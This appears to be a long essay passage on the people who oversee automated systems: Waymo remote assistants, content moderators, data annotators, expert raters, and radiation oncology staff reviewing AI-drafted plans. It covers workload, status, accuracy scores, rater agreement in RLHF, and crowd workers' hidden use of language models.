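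Waymo carries passengers with nobody in the front of the car. Its remote assistants respond to requests from the car for help, such as with getting past a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. The assistants therefore do not have to watch an empty road for hours, but the arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, so a remote assistant waiting for a request could not have saved her.

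Remote assistants can also have too much to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said that the surge of requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Even conscientious assistants could not have answered every car at once, so workload is enough to explain the slow responses without assuming low morale.

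These jobs may also carry less recognition than Vasquez's did. Uber's operators worked beside the cars and could take suggestions to a manager in person. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, far from the passengers they help. Public discussion of such workers has focused on where they are and what control they have over the car. There is much less public evidence about their pay, how they see the job or how often they give the car a wrong answer.

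## Content moderators

Rafaela Vasquez moderated Facebook posts before she became a safety driver. Content moderators decide whether posts, images, videos and accounts break a platform's rules, and remove or restrict those that do. Because they make decisions all day instead of waiting for a rare fault, as safety drivers do, the vigilance decrement is probably less of a problem for them than haste, disturbing material and the job's low standing.

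### A moderator's shift

A moderator works through a queue of material that users or software have flagged. The moderator checks each item against the platform's policies, then leaves it up, removes it, or warns or bans the user. Many moderators must meet both a quota of items and a target for accuracy, according to *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites 2019 reporting on moderators whose employers regularly audited their decisions and expected an accuracy score above 95%.

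The time moderators spend on each decision varies. *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (Roberts, Wood and Eadon, 2023) describes a chat platform, called FanBase in the study, where an established moderator handled 500 user reports a week. That would allow just under five minutes per report in a 40-hour week. One moderator could recognise gore within two seconds. Spam took longer because the moderator had to read the messages, open a screen with more context, run any link through a virus checker and then decide whether to ban the sender. Some moderators elsewhere make a thousand or more decisions a day, which would allow at most about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

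Software now makes most of the easy decisions. It can remove a post by itself or send a doubtful one to a person, sometimes with a suggested label. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. People may still do more than 3% of the work, because moderators may also review videos that turn out to be acceptable.

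Moderators oversee AI for only part of their day, such as when they hear an appeal against an automated removal. When they answer a user's complaint, they are judging another person's post. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that even these judgments may later be used to train an automated system.

### How people in dirty work keep their self-respect

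The sociologist Everett Hughes introduced the idea of dirty work in 1951. Ashforth and Kreiner describe three sources of taint in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*. Physical taint comes from things like rubbish, death or danger. Social taint comes from serving others or dealing with stigmatised people, and moral taint comes from work that seems sinful or deceptive. The same dirt can have different meanings in different jobs. At one hospital, the morgue attendant always took off a bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, but surgeons often kept theirs on.

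One might expect people in such jobs to think badly of themselves, but research mostly finds that they do not. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, argue that stigma pushes workers together and produces a strong workgroup culture, which gives them several ways to defend their self-respect:

- **Reframing** changes the meaning of the work. A moderator who removes images of abuse can regard this as protecting children.
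- **Recalibrating** changes the standard for judging it, so that one serious case matters more than a thousand pieces of spam.
- **Refocusing** moves attention to untainted parts of the job, such as good colleagues.
- **Selective comparison** sets the job beside a worse one. A FanBase supervisor recalled a previous employer where the team that reviewed child abuse images had to fight to stay out of the basement.

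Workers can also give less weight to the opinions of outsiders who do not understand the job. These defences may not fully succeed. *Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work* combines the theory with system justification theory, which holds that people often accept a social order as fair even when they rank low in it.

Secrecy and outsourcing make these defences harder to use. Moderators who may not describe their work cannot explain to friends why it matters. One of Spence and colleagues' interviewees told their grandparents only that they were a researcher. Confidentiality agreements are only part of the reason, since moderators also kept quiet to protect their families from the details. Outsourcing can also break up the workgroup. Pidoux and colleagues found that some employers put moderators on contracts of a few months or call them "customer service representatives", a title that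 makes it difficult for them to build pride in moderation as an occupation.

Moderators may also hide the harm their work does to them, to protect their occupational identity. In *Behind the Screen* (2019), a book based on interviews with moderators, Sarah Roberts found that people who said the work had not affected them often then told stories suggesting that it had. As Spence and colleagues summarise her argument, admitting to harm might imply that a moderator could not do the job.

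Some moderators identify with the platform instead of the occupation. Gan (2023) interviewed TikTok moderators for a Stanford honours thesis, *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, and argued that they identified with the company to cope with high pressure and little discretion. The company's culture gave them further reasons to decide cases as the company wanted, but their identification with it eventually "collapsed" through burnout or disillusionment. Identifying with the company would make a moderator more consistent for a while, which is useful if the company's rules are good, but it could also make the moderator less likely to question a bad rule.

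### A platform that treated moderators well

FanBase employed its moderators directly and treated them better than most platforms do. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 19 of the roughly 40 people on its US team. The average salary was $90,000, according to the head of policy. Moderators could opt out of types of content, ask colleagues for a second opinion at any time and help write the rules. They had to get a second opinion before deleting a very large chat room.

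Some of these practices probably improved decisions as well as morale. In one case, moderators debated for an hour or two how to treat false claims about the US election. One worried that the mostly left-leaning team was being too lenient with right-wing rooms because it feared looking biased. The debate reached no firm conclusion, but it let moderators examine an error they might all have been making. At FanBase's usual pace, a moderator handles about 25 reports in two hours, so an employer that strictly enforces its quota will discourage such discussions.

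The moderators' sense of mission also seems to have made them quicker to act. Far-right extremists had used FanBase to plan a violent event a few years earlier, and several moderators felt responsible for preventing another. One said it was better to be slightly too strict than to have someone die and FanBase appear in the newspapers. In signal detection terms, this is a shift of criterion, which catches more dangerous rooms but also raises more false alarms. Some users complained that the team was too quick to act. However, a company that had just received terrible publicity might have demanded strictness even from moderators who felt no such mission.

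Although moderators were respected, they earned less than engineers, and one team leader said she could not get through the working day if she thought about this too much. Many moderators were paid by the hour, which one took as evidence that the rest of the company did not understand emergencies. Good treatment also could not undo trauma from earlier jobs, and one moderator still could not watch some kinds of violence in PG-13 films.

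Roberts and colleagues conclude that autonomy, peer support, financial security and respect were fundamental to the moderators' stamina. This fits what the moderators said, but the study had no comparison team without these advantages, and ten of the 19 moderators had been at FanBase for seven months or less. The study also did not measure whether FanBase's moderators made fewer mistakes than other moderators.

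### Outsourced moderators and the campaign for recognition

Pidoux and colleagues surveyed moderators who worked in very different conditions. The researchers wrote the questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which distributed it. Of the 81 respondents, 78 were or had been content moderators, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. The 63 who answered a question about problems at work reported the following.

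| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Low pay | 89% |
| High emotional stress | 86% |
| Fear of reprisal for speaking up | 83% |
| Sudden termination of contracts | 75% |
| Lack of psychological support | 75% |
| Few opportunities for advancement | 68% |
| Strict confidentiality agreements | 67% |
| Unclear expectations and guidelines | 63% |

Of the 56 people who disclosed their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya were about $590. About six in ten worked more than eight hours a day. The sample probably overstates how common these problems are, because 83% of respondents were unemployed at the time and the union reached them through its own network. But a survey of current staff could understate the problems, because people who still have the job may be too frightened to answer.

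Fear of reprisal affects oversight as well as morale, because a moderator who sees that a rule is failing may say nothing, particularly if their contract ends in a few weeks. Pidoux and colleagues also note that platforms often write their guidelines for English-speaking countries, so African moderators can lack adequate rules for the material they review. They cite earlier research in which employers encouraged outsourced moderators to apply their relevant expertise only superficially. An employer may therefore lose the benefit of a moderator's knowledge even when the moderator is as careful as before.

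Pidoux and colleagues object to calling content moderation "dirty work" because the label can undermine workers who want others to recognise their skill. The union's members want better conditions and acknowledgement that moderation takes expertise, but they do not reject the work itself. Dirty-work theory mainly explains how people live with a stigma, whereas the union is trying to remove it.

Ashforth and Kreiner describe how other occupations have gained respectability. American cosmetic surgeons did so in the twentieth century by setting up credentialing bodies, standardising their methods and associating themselves with mainstream medicine. Tattooists were less centrally organised and less successful, but they benefited from hygiene standards, training and a change of name to "tattoo artists".

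Some moderators in Germany want to take a similar route. In *From Data Workers to Data Workers*, Aaliyah and Omar (2026) made a podcast about workers organising in Kenya. Omar, who has worked for the contractor Telus International since 2017, wants Germany to recognise moderation officially as an occupation. Without recognition, he says, years of experience can look like a gap in a CV. He also expects recognition to help moderators demand better wages and more holiday. Recognition could improve oversight if it came with training and a way to keep experienced people, but the campaign has not yet tested this.

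### Disturbing material or low standing?

Moderators' distress could come from what they see or from how others treat them. Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 paid moderators from eight countries in 2022, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive images, poor sleep, anxiety around children and a darker view of other people. These symptoms resemble those of police officers and others who encounter trauma at work. Low status alone would not explain why seeing a child brought back thoughts of abuse.

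One interviewee had noticed higher turnover among people who reviewed the most traumatic content than among those who reviewed bullying or election misinformation. If this is generally true, exposure must affect who stays, because both groups have low standing. Moderators who see distressing material more often also report more distress and secondary trauma, but this relationship is weaker among those who have supportive colleagues or receive feedback about the importance of their role. So how people regard the work may change how the material affects them, although moderators in good health may also find it easier to get on with colleagues.

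Low standing also causes harm. Spence and colleagues' interviewees described stress from quotas and from managers who did not appreciate what the work involved. Managers who had done the job themselves tended to show them more respect. One interviewee described being called in to discuss missed targets by a manager who had not watched the material. Better treatment by that manager would have reduced the stress of the job, though not the distress caused by the videos.

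Police who investigate online child exploitation are a useful comparison for moderators because they see similar material but have a more respected occupation. Spence and colleagues cite studies of these officers with conflicting results. Some found high rates of secondary trauma and absence from work, while a survey found that the officers had higher wellbeing than adults in general. Status may therefore help, but it does not reliably protect people. Police also differ from moderators in training, pay and the power to pursue offenders, any of which could explain better wellbeing.

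Support from colleagues has more consistent results than formal services. Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators for *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* and emphasised the value of this support. In the survey reported in *Content moderator coping strategies*, support from colleagues was associated with less distress and higher wellbeing, but there was no link between wellbeing services and lower distress. Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) reports that a dedicated service did help in a later survey of 160 workers at one company. Services differ in quality, and the most distressed moderators may use them most, which would hide a benefit.

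These studies measured moderators' health, not their decisions, and distress could improve or worsen those decisions. Many of Spence and colleagues' interviewees learned to suppress their feelings, and one said that coworkers seemed to turn into robots. Detachment might help a moderator apply the rules consistently, or it might lead them to overlook a child who needs help. One interviewee who could not detach felt responsible for staying with a victim through a video, and so watched more than the job required. This shows commitment, but it would also make a quota harder to meet.

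### What an accuracy score measures

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes error rates for its whole moderation system, including software and people. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About one in eleven actions on Facebook was therefore a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate, but as a share of all content, of which Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% in a quarter of 2025.

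Both kinds of figure can be right. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 of 100,000 posts and 90 of those removals are mistakes. Its removals are wrong 9% of the time, but it has wrongly removed only 0.09% of all posts. Neither number measures how many harmful posts it missed. Meta estimates this by having samples of content labelled and calculating the prevalence of violations.

In explaining how it measures precision, Meta acknowledges that the labels can be wrong too, and says that it may have two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreement. This catches individual slips, but reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. Changes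 in how reviewers work can therefore cause a large change in an error statistic.

An individual moderator's accuracy score has the same weakness, because it usually measures agreement with an auditor. If the auditor is right 95% of the time, a moderator who is always right will score 95%, narrowly missing a target of more than 95%, while one who makes exactly the auditor's mistakes will score 100%. The score therefore cannot show that a moderator understands a case better than the auditor does. Agreement is still worth measuring, since users deserve consistent treatment and most auditors presumably know the rules well.

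When audits are small, a moderator's score depends partly on luck. If a moderator agrees with the auditor 97% of the time and the employer checks 50 random decisions, there is a 19% chance of three or more disagreements, which gives a score of 94% or less. A moderator who could lose their job over a low score has good reason to predict the auditor's decision instead of forming an independent judgment. This is a form of rubber-stamping, although the moderator defers to the decision they expect from the auditor rather than to a machine's.

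Quotas create a different pressure, which is to work faster. A moderator who is behind will save time by reading less of the context, which lowers sensitivity, or by choosing whichever action needs the least explanation, which shifts the criterion. The interviews with moderators support the claim that quotas cause stress, but they cannot show how many errors quotas cause. An employer could measure this by varying the quota at random and having experts re-examine the decisions without knowing the quota. The experts would also need to check posts that moderators left up, because reviewing only removals would not detect misses.

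### Replacement by AI

In 2025, TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin, including 150 in the department that moderated content for German-speaking countries. AI or outside contractors would take over the work, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2025). Staff held a one-day strike in July (Desmarais, 2025) and another in September. *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) reports that many of those who lost their jobs went to the labour court. In *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), a statement published by The Left Berlin, the union ver.di argued that conditions at the contractors were much worse.

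The cuts soon spread. In August 2025, TikTok announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. A year later, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain were affecting hundreds of workers as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside moderation companies, which include Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Meta planned for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026)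 suggests that 90% of reviewers would be replaced, but the number of jobs lost could be quite different.

AI already does some of this work better than people. In Meta's early tests, it caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If the teams examined the same posts as the AI, they missed at least half of the violations. Meta did not say that they did, so the teams may never have received many of the posts. In either case, the gap could exist without low morale, because software can examine far more material than any team and notice combinations of details that look harmless separately.

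Meta plans to give AI the repetitive review of graphic content and have people train and evaluate the AI and handle high-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. If this happens, the remaining moderators may see less disturbing material and have higher-status jobs. But Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what gets past the algorithm, including terrorism and child abuse. Moderators who mainly review what software misses or cannot classify may have fewer but harder cases.

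A harder queue will also make moderators look worse. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 posts are easy and moderators judge 99% of them correctly, while the other 100 are hard and moderators judge 80% correctly. Their overall accuracy is 97.1%. If AI takes all the easy posts, the same moderators' accuracy will fall to 80%, with no change in skill or effort. An employer that kept a 95% target would conclude that its moderators had become careless, and might supervise them more tightly just when the work required more discretion.

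There is little public evidence on how well the remaining moderators do this work. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which it credited to large language models. These figures show that the system improved but don't isolate the contribution of the people who oversee it. The improvement may also hide a training problem. New moderators at FanBase handled ordinary reports for six months before choosing a speciality. If software handles those reports, employers will have to find another way to teach people to judge the difficult ones.

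## Data annotators and expert raters

Data annotators and raters are hired mainly to train software, whereas a platform may reuse a content moderator's decisions for that purpose. Annotators label material such as photographs, and a system learns from the labels. Raters judge the answers of an existing system, usually by scoring them or choosing the better of two. Both are unusual overseers because they seldom stop a bad output from reaching anyone, but their judgments define what the system learns to treat as good.

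### How ratings change a model

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they first use people's ratings to train a reward model, software that predicts how a person would rate an answer. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. Raters who regularly prefer confident answers to accurate ones can therefore make a chatbot overconfident with everyone who uses it, whereas a moderator who overlooks a harmful post makes one mistake.

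Random mistakes do less damage than mistakes that many raters share. A bored rater who clicks at random favours no particular kind of answer, so random mistakes largely cancel out if the developer collects enough ratings. Shared mistakes remain, and the reward model learns them as if they were real preferences.

Raters often disagree. The same paper reports that raters agreed 76% of the time at OpenAI, which selected raters who tended to agree with one another, and 63% of the time at Anthropic. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If one answer is always better and raters make mistakes independently, 63% agreement implies that each rater is right about 75% of the time, and 76% agreement implies about 86%. But many questions about a chatbot's answer have no single correct judgment, and disagreement on those may reflect different values.

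*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgment from raters whose judgments serve as independent evidence. A rater who disagrees with the developer has made a mistake in the first case, but in the second may have noticed something the developer missed. The paper places a 2022 Anthropic study in the evidence category because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic recruited many of these workers from the most productive people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Over 70% had been to university.

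### A rating task from instructions to payment

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a typical task. A rater who agrees to take part reads 15 excerpts from conversations between doctors and patients and rates qualities of the doctors. The researchers will use the ratings to train models that predict how people judge doctors' communication.

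The researchers expect the task to take 25 minutes, or 100 seconds per excerpt. At $15.87 an hour, a rater earns $6.61 for the task, or 44 cents per excerpt. The researchers can refuse to pay a rater who gives nonsensical or repetitive answers, finishes impossibly fast, or uses AI for any question.

These conditions discourage only obvious carelessness. A rater who skims each excerpt, waits a little and gives plausible middling scores will probably get paid. The researchers cannot simply count that rater's errors, because there is no agreed correct score for how kind a doctor sounded.

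Rating a chatbot often involves more than choosing a score. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes reading a conversation between a user and a chatbot, checking it against a "bible" of rules for how the chatbot should respond, scoring it from 1 to 5 and writing a justification. Some users had asked whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. Requiring a justification makes it harder to score a conversation without reading it, although a rater can ask another chatbot to write the justification.

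### Hidden workers and clients' categories

MTurk was nicknamed "artificial artificial intelligence" because customers seemed to be getting results from software when people were doing the work (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri used the title phrase for such labour. They argued that many apparently automated services depend on people whom customers never see, and that progress in automation keeps creating new small tasks that machines cannot yet do.

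This invisibility makes it hard for workers to form an occupational identity. The defences that dirty-work theory describes depend on a workgroup, but MTurk workers usually work alone, and employers know them only by ID numbers. Gray and Suri found that many workers nevertheless built their own networks to share advice and point each other to good tasks.

Annotators who work in an office with colleagues may still have little say over the labels. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed two annotation companies in 2019 and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and engineers who use labelled data. The company in Buenos Aires paid its roughly 200 employees, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid most of them per picture.

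In one project, the Sofia team classified faces for a client developing facial recognition for phones. The client's emailed instructions were to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican", with no separate category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell from a photograph whether a person was over 65, Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around someone's eyes and said everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him about the labels.

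In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the team to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and let the annotators choose the categories. The annotators were uncomfortable with this freedom. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category, and a quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer named Elisabeth recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along."

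Clients' categories usually prevailed without argument. Annotators sent doubtful cases up through reviewers and managers to the client, and people at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. By this definition, an annotator who notices that a category makes no sense can only lower their score by acting on it, like a moderator who understands a case better than the auditor. Many annotators also did not know what the labels were for, so they had difficulty judging whether a category would cause problems.

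The interviews may understate annotators' doubts. Many interviewees in Sofia had limited English and gave simplified answers, and the company's founder had helped choose whom to interview. Tight deadlines also gave annotators a practical reason to welcome clear instructions, whatever they thought of the categories.

### Telling workers what the labels are for

Telling annotators the purpose of their work might make them more careful. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested this on 2,471 MTurk workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, who did not know that they were in an experiment. Each worker's job was to click on the exact centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image.

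The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three descriptions of the job. They told the first group that it was labelling tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked it for its work. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". They gave the third group the same instructions as the second, but added that they would discard its work.

Workers first had to take a colour-blindness test, watch an unskippable three-minute instruction video and pass a quiz, all without pay. The first image took about five minutes and paid 10 cents. Each further image paid a cent less until the rate reached 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image. The most persistent worker labelled 77 images in 2 hours and 35 minutes, which at these rates earned $1.90.

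| | Labelling tumour cells | No explanation | Work to be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Meaning increased participation and the number of images labelled. After adjusting for differences between the two countries, workers who were told about tumour cells were 4.6 percentage points more likely to label at least one image than those given no explanation, and 8.5 points more likely to label at least five. Meaning did not significantly improve quality. The estimated gain was only 0.7 points, which is smaller than the table suggests because the estimate gives more weight to people who labelled many images. American workers may have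 become slightly more accurate, but Indian workers did not.

Workers who expected the researchers to discard their work labelled about as many images as those who heard no explanation, but their accuracy was 7.2 points lower. They were also less likely to start the task, though this difference could be due to chance.

Pointless work may have made these workers careless, but they also had good reason to think that nobody would check their labels. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that this removed the incentive to click carefully. In a survey afterwards, workers in this group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than those who had heard no explanation. The survey reached only people who had finished, so it probably missed the most discouraged. Still, the result fits the flight-simulation experiments in which students made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy.

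Encouraging people to continue might also get an employer more labels of lower quality. Once workers had labelled more than ten images, their accuracy was 14 points lower than on their first few. By then they earned 2 cents an image and may have been tired or hurrying. The quality score is a hit rate, so it doesn't count clicks where there was no cell.

The experiment's main strength is that it varied what workers believed about the job while keeping the task and pay scale the same. But it involved only a single task, which workers could leave at any time. Annotators who have spent years in the occupation, or who have lost a better job, might react differently. Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to other short-term work but are cautious about applying them to longer employment.

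### Raters who use a language model

Raters can now put in less effort by having a language model do the job. The first well-known estimate of how often this happens came in June 2023 from Veselovsky and colleagues, who paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained software to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of workers' typing and pasting. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 people, and ChatGPT could do the task easily.

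The following month, some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic studies. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), they estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, directly asking workers not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image they could not copy together reduced the estimate from 28% to 16%.

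By 2025, the rate of AI use depended heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They looked for participants who copied questions and pasted in answers, and also asked whether they had used AI. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Both groups received $1.25 and had approval rates above 98% for previous work, so neither the fee nor a bad record explains the gap. Low morale may not explain it either, because about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some belonged to coordinated operations.

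When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The ban did not make people more willing to do the task.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Most of them excluded the suspect answers, but 14% reported including some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI for parts of this survey, so the habit is not confined to low-paid workers.

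All these figures concern written answers. Ratings are harder to monitor, because a rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on its choice without pasting anything into the task. Raters could use chatbots less often than people who write answers, because clicking is already easy, or more often, because they are unlikely to be caught.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave 410 crowd workers subjective labelling tasks, with and without labels suggested by a language model. The workers adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed, and they felt more confident with the suggestions than without them. When the researchers used these labels to test language models, the models appeared to perform better. This resembles rubber-stamping, although the workers were no faster with the suggestions and may have believed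 that they were judging for themselves.

There is a reasonable case for letting a model do the labelling openly. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers at classifying tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the cost. A rater who secretly consults a model may therefore submit better labels than one who doesn't, but the developer doesn't get the independent human check it is paying for.

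The usual safeguards can hide this. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of the items, and the majority will be right on 90%. If all three instead copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, they will always agree, but the majority will be right on only 80%. A developer who judges quality by agreement would think the ratings had improved a lot, even though the majority's ratings had become less accurate.

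### Doctors, lawyers and writers as raters

As chatbots took on professional work, developers began hiring professionals to judge it. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid doctors $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere to judge which patients needed care most urgently. By contrast, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that data workers there earned an average of $58.76 a month from online platforms for about 12 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. About 60% of them had a bachelor's or technical degree, so the pay gap is not simply between educated and uneducated people.

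Employers also supervise expert raters and crowd workers differently. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), researchers paid three postgraduate experts $30 an hour, with bonuses for good work. For another part of the project, they hired MTurk workers, hid test questions in their tasks and rejected the work of anyone who failed them.

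But high hourly pay does not always bring trust or security. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, uses AI to interview applicants and requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. A Mercor spokeswoman quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) said that the software also stops contractors from using AI to critique the AI, which some had already done. Expert standing and better pay evidently did not prevent this, though a few cases are not enough to tell whether experts do it less than other raters.

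Many of these professionals took the work after losing better jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off employees, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among them, as well as people with full-time jobs who rate answers in their spare time. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes The Verge's account of Katya, who had moved from journalism to content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. She answered an advertisement for work at $45 an hour and enjoyed the work, but the company paused the project two days after she started. A screenwriter in the same Verge feature, which Longreads also quotes, called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme".

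Some raters believe that they are training their own replacements. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," said Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, in an interview quoted by Futurism. This looks like a clear case of identity threat, but raters have little to gain from doing the job badly, because one person's poor work would hardly delay automation and could cost that person their income. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles, reasoned that AI would continue whether or not he took part. A rater who thinks this way can resent the technology and still rate carefully. Reviewing articles also lets a former journalist keep using editorial judgment, which may soften the loss of the job.

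It is harder to establish whether experts give better ratings. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which the combined judgments of non-experts were as good as experts' judgments on several language tasks. This is plausible because if five independent raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority judgment will be right about 90% of the time.

Adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate, however, if most of them would be fooled. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fluent, reassuring language, and each non-expert independently has a 40% chance of recognising the problem, a majority of five will catch it only 32% of the time. One doctor who knows the drug would be more useful than any number of people who do not. The doctor's advantage comes from knowledge, so it would remain even if everyone involved treated the job as menial.

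Studies that use expert opinion as the answer key can also make experts look better than they are, because any disagreement counts as the crowd worker's mistake. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) instead collected judgments of AI medical errors from several groups, including medical students, AI researchers, general practitioners and fact-checkers. Comparing such groups can show where they disagree, but deciding who is right requires evidence independent of all of them, such as a patient's later diagnosis or an error the researchers planted.

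An employer could also use planted errors to test the effect of standing separately from that of knowledge. It could give similar doctors the same cases, time and pay, describe the job to half of them as clinical review and to the other half as data labelling, and count the errors each group misses and the false alarms it raises. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment cost $789 in wages. Paying 100 American doctors for an hour each at the rate in *Sense and Sensitivity* would cost $20,000, more than most academic studies pay their participants but very little for a company that already hires doctors as raters.

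## Cancer specialists and loan consultants who approve machine decisions

Some professionals keep their title and salary while a machine takes over the part of the job they trained for, and much of their remaining work is approving its output. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed such a group for a year in a North American hospital system that treats cancer with radiation.

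In radiation treatment, a radiation oncologist guides the patient's care, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist designs a plan that gives the tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy organs around it. Mistakes are hard to undo because radiation kills tissue. The hospital had introduced commercial AI software, which the researchers call RadPlan, to draft these plans for staff to review and adjust.

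The study had 42 participants: 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and they watched staff think aloud at work in 52 sessions.

### Faster plans and fewer alternatives

By the hospital's usual measures, RadPlan was a success. Planning became 15% faster, the plans were slightly better and staff felt more confident.

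But staff were also checking less. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. "It looks good enough," she said during one session, and she later admitted she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". Some of the time saved may have come from making fewer plans.

No errors occurred at this stage, and the plans stayed within acceptable limits, but this is weak evidence that the reduced checking was safe. If RadPlan drafts a dangerous plan once in every 1,000 cases, there is an 82% chance that it will draft none for the first 200 patients. The hospital's record would then probably be clean even if nobody checked the plans.

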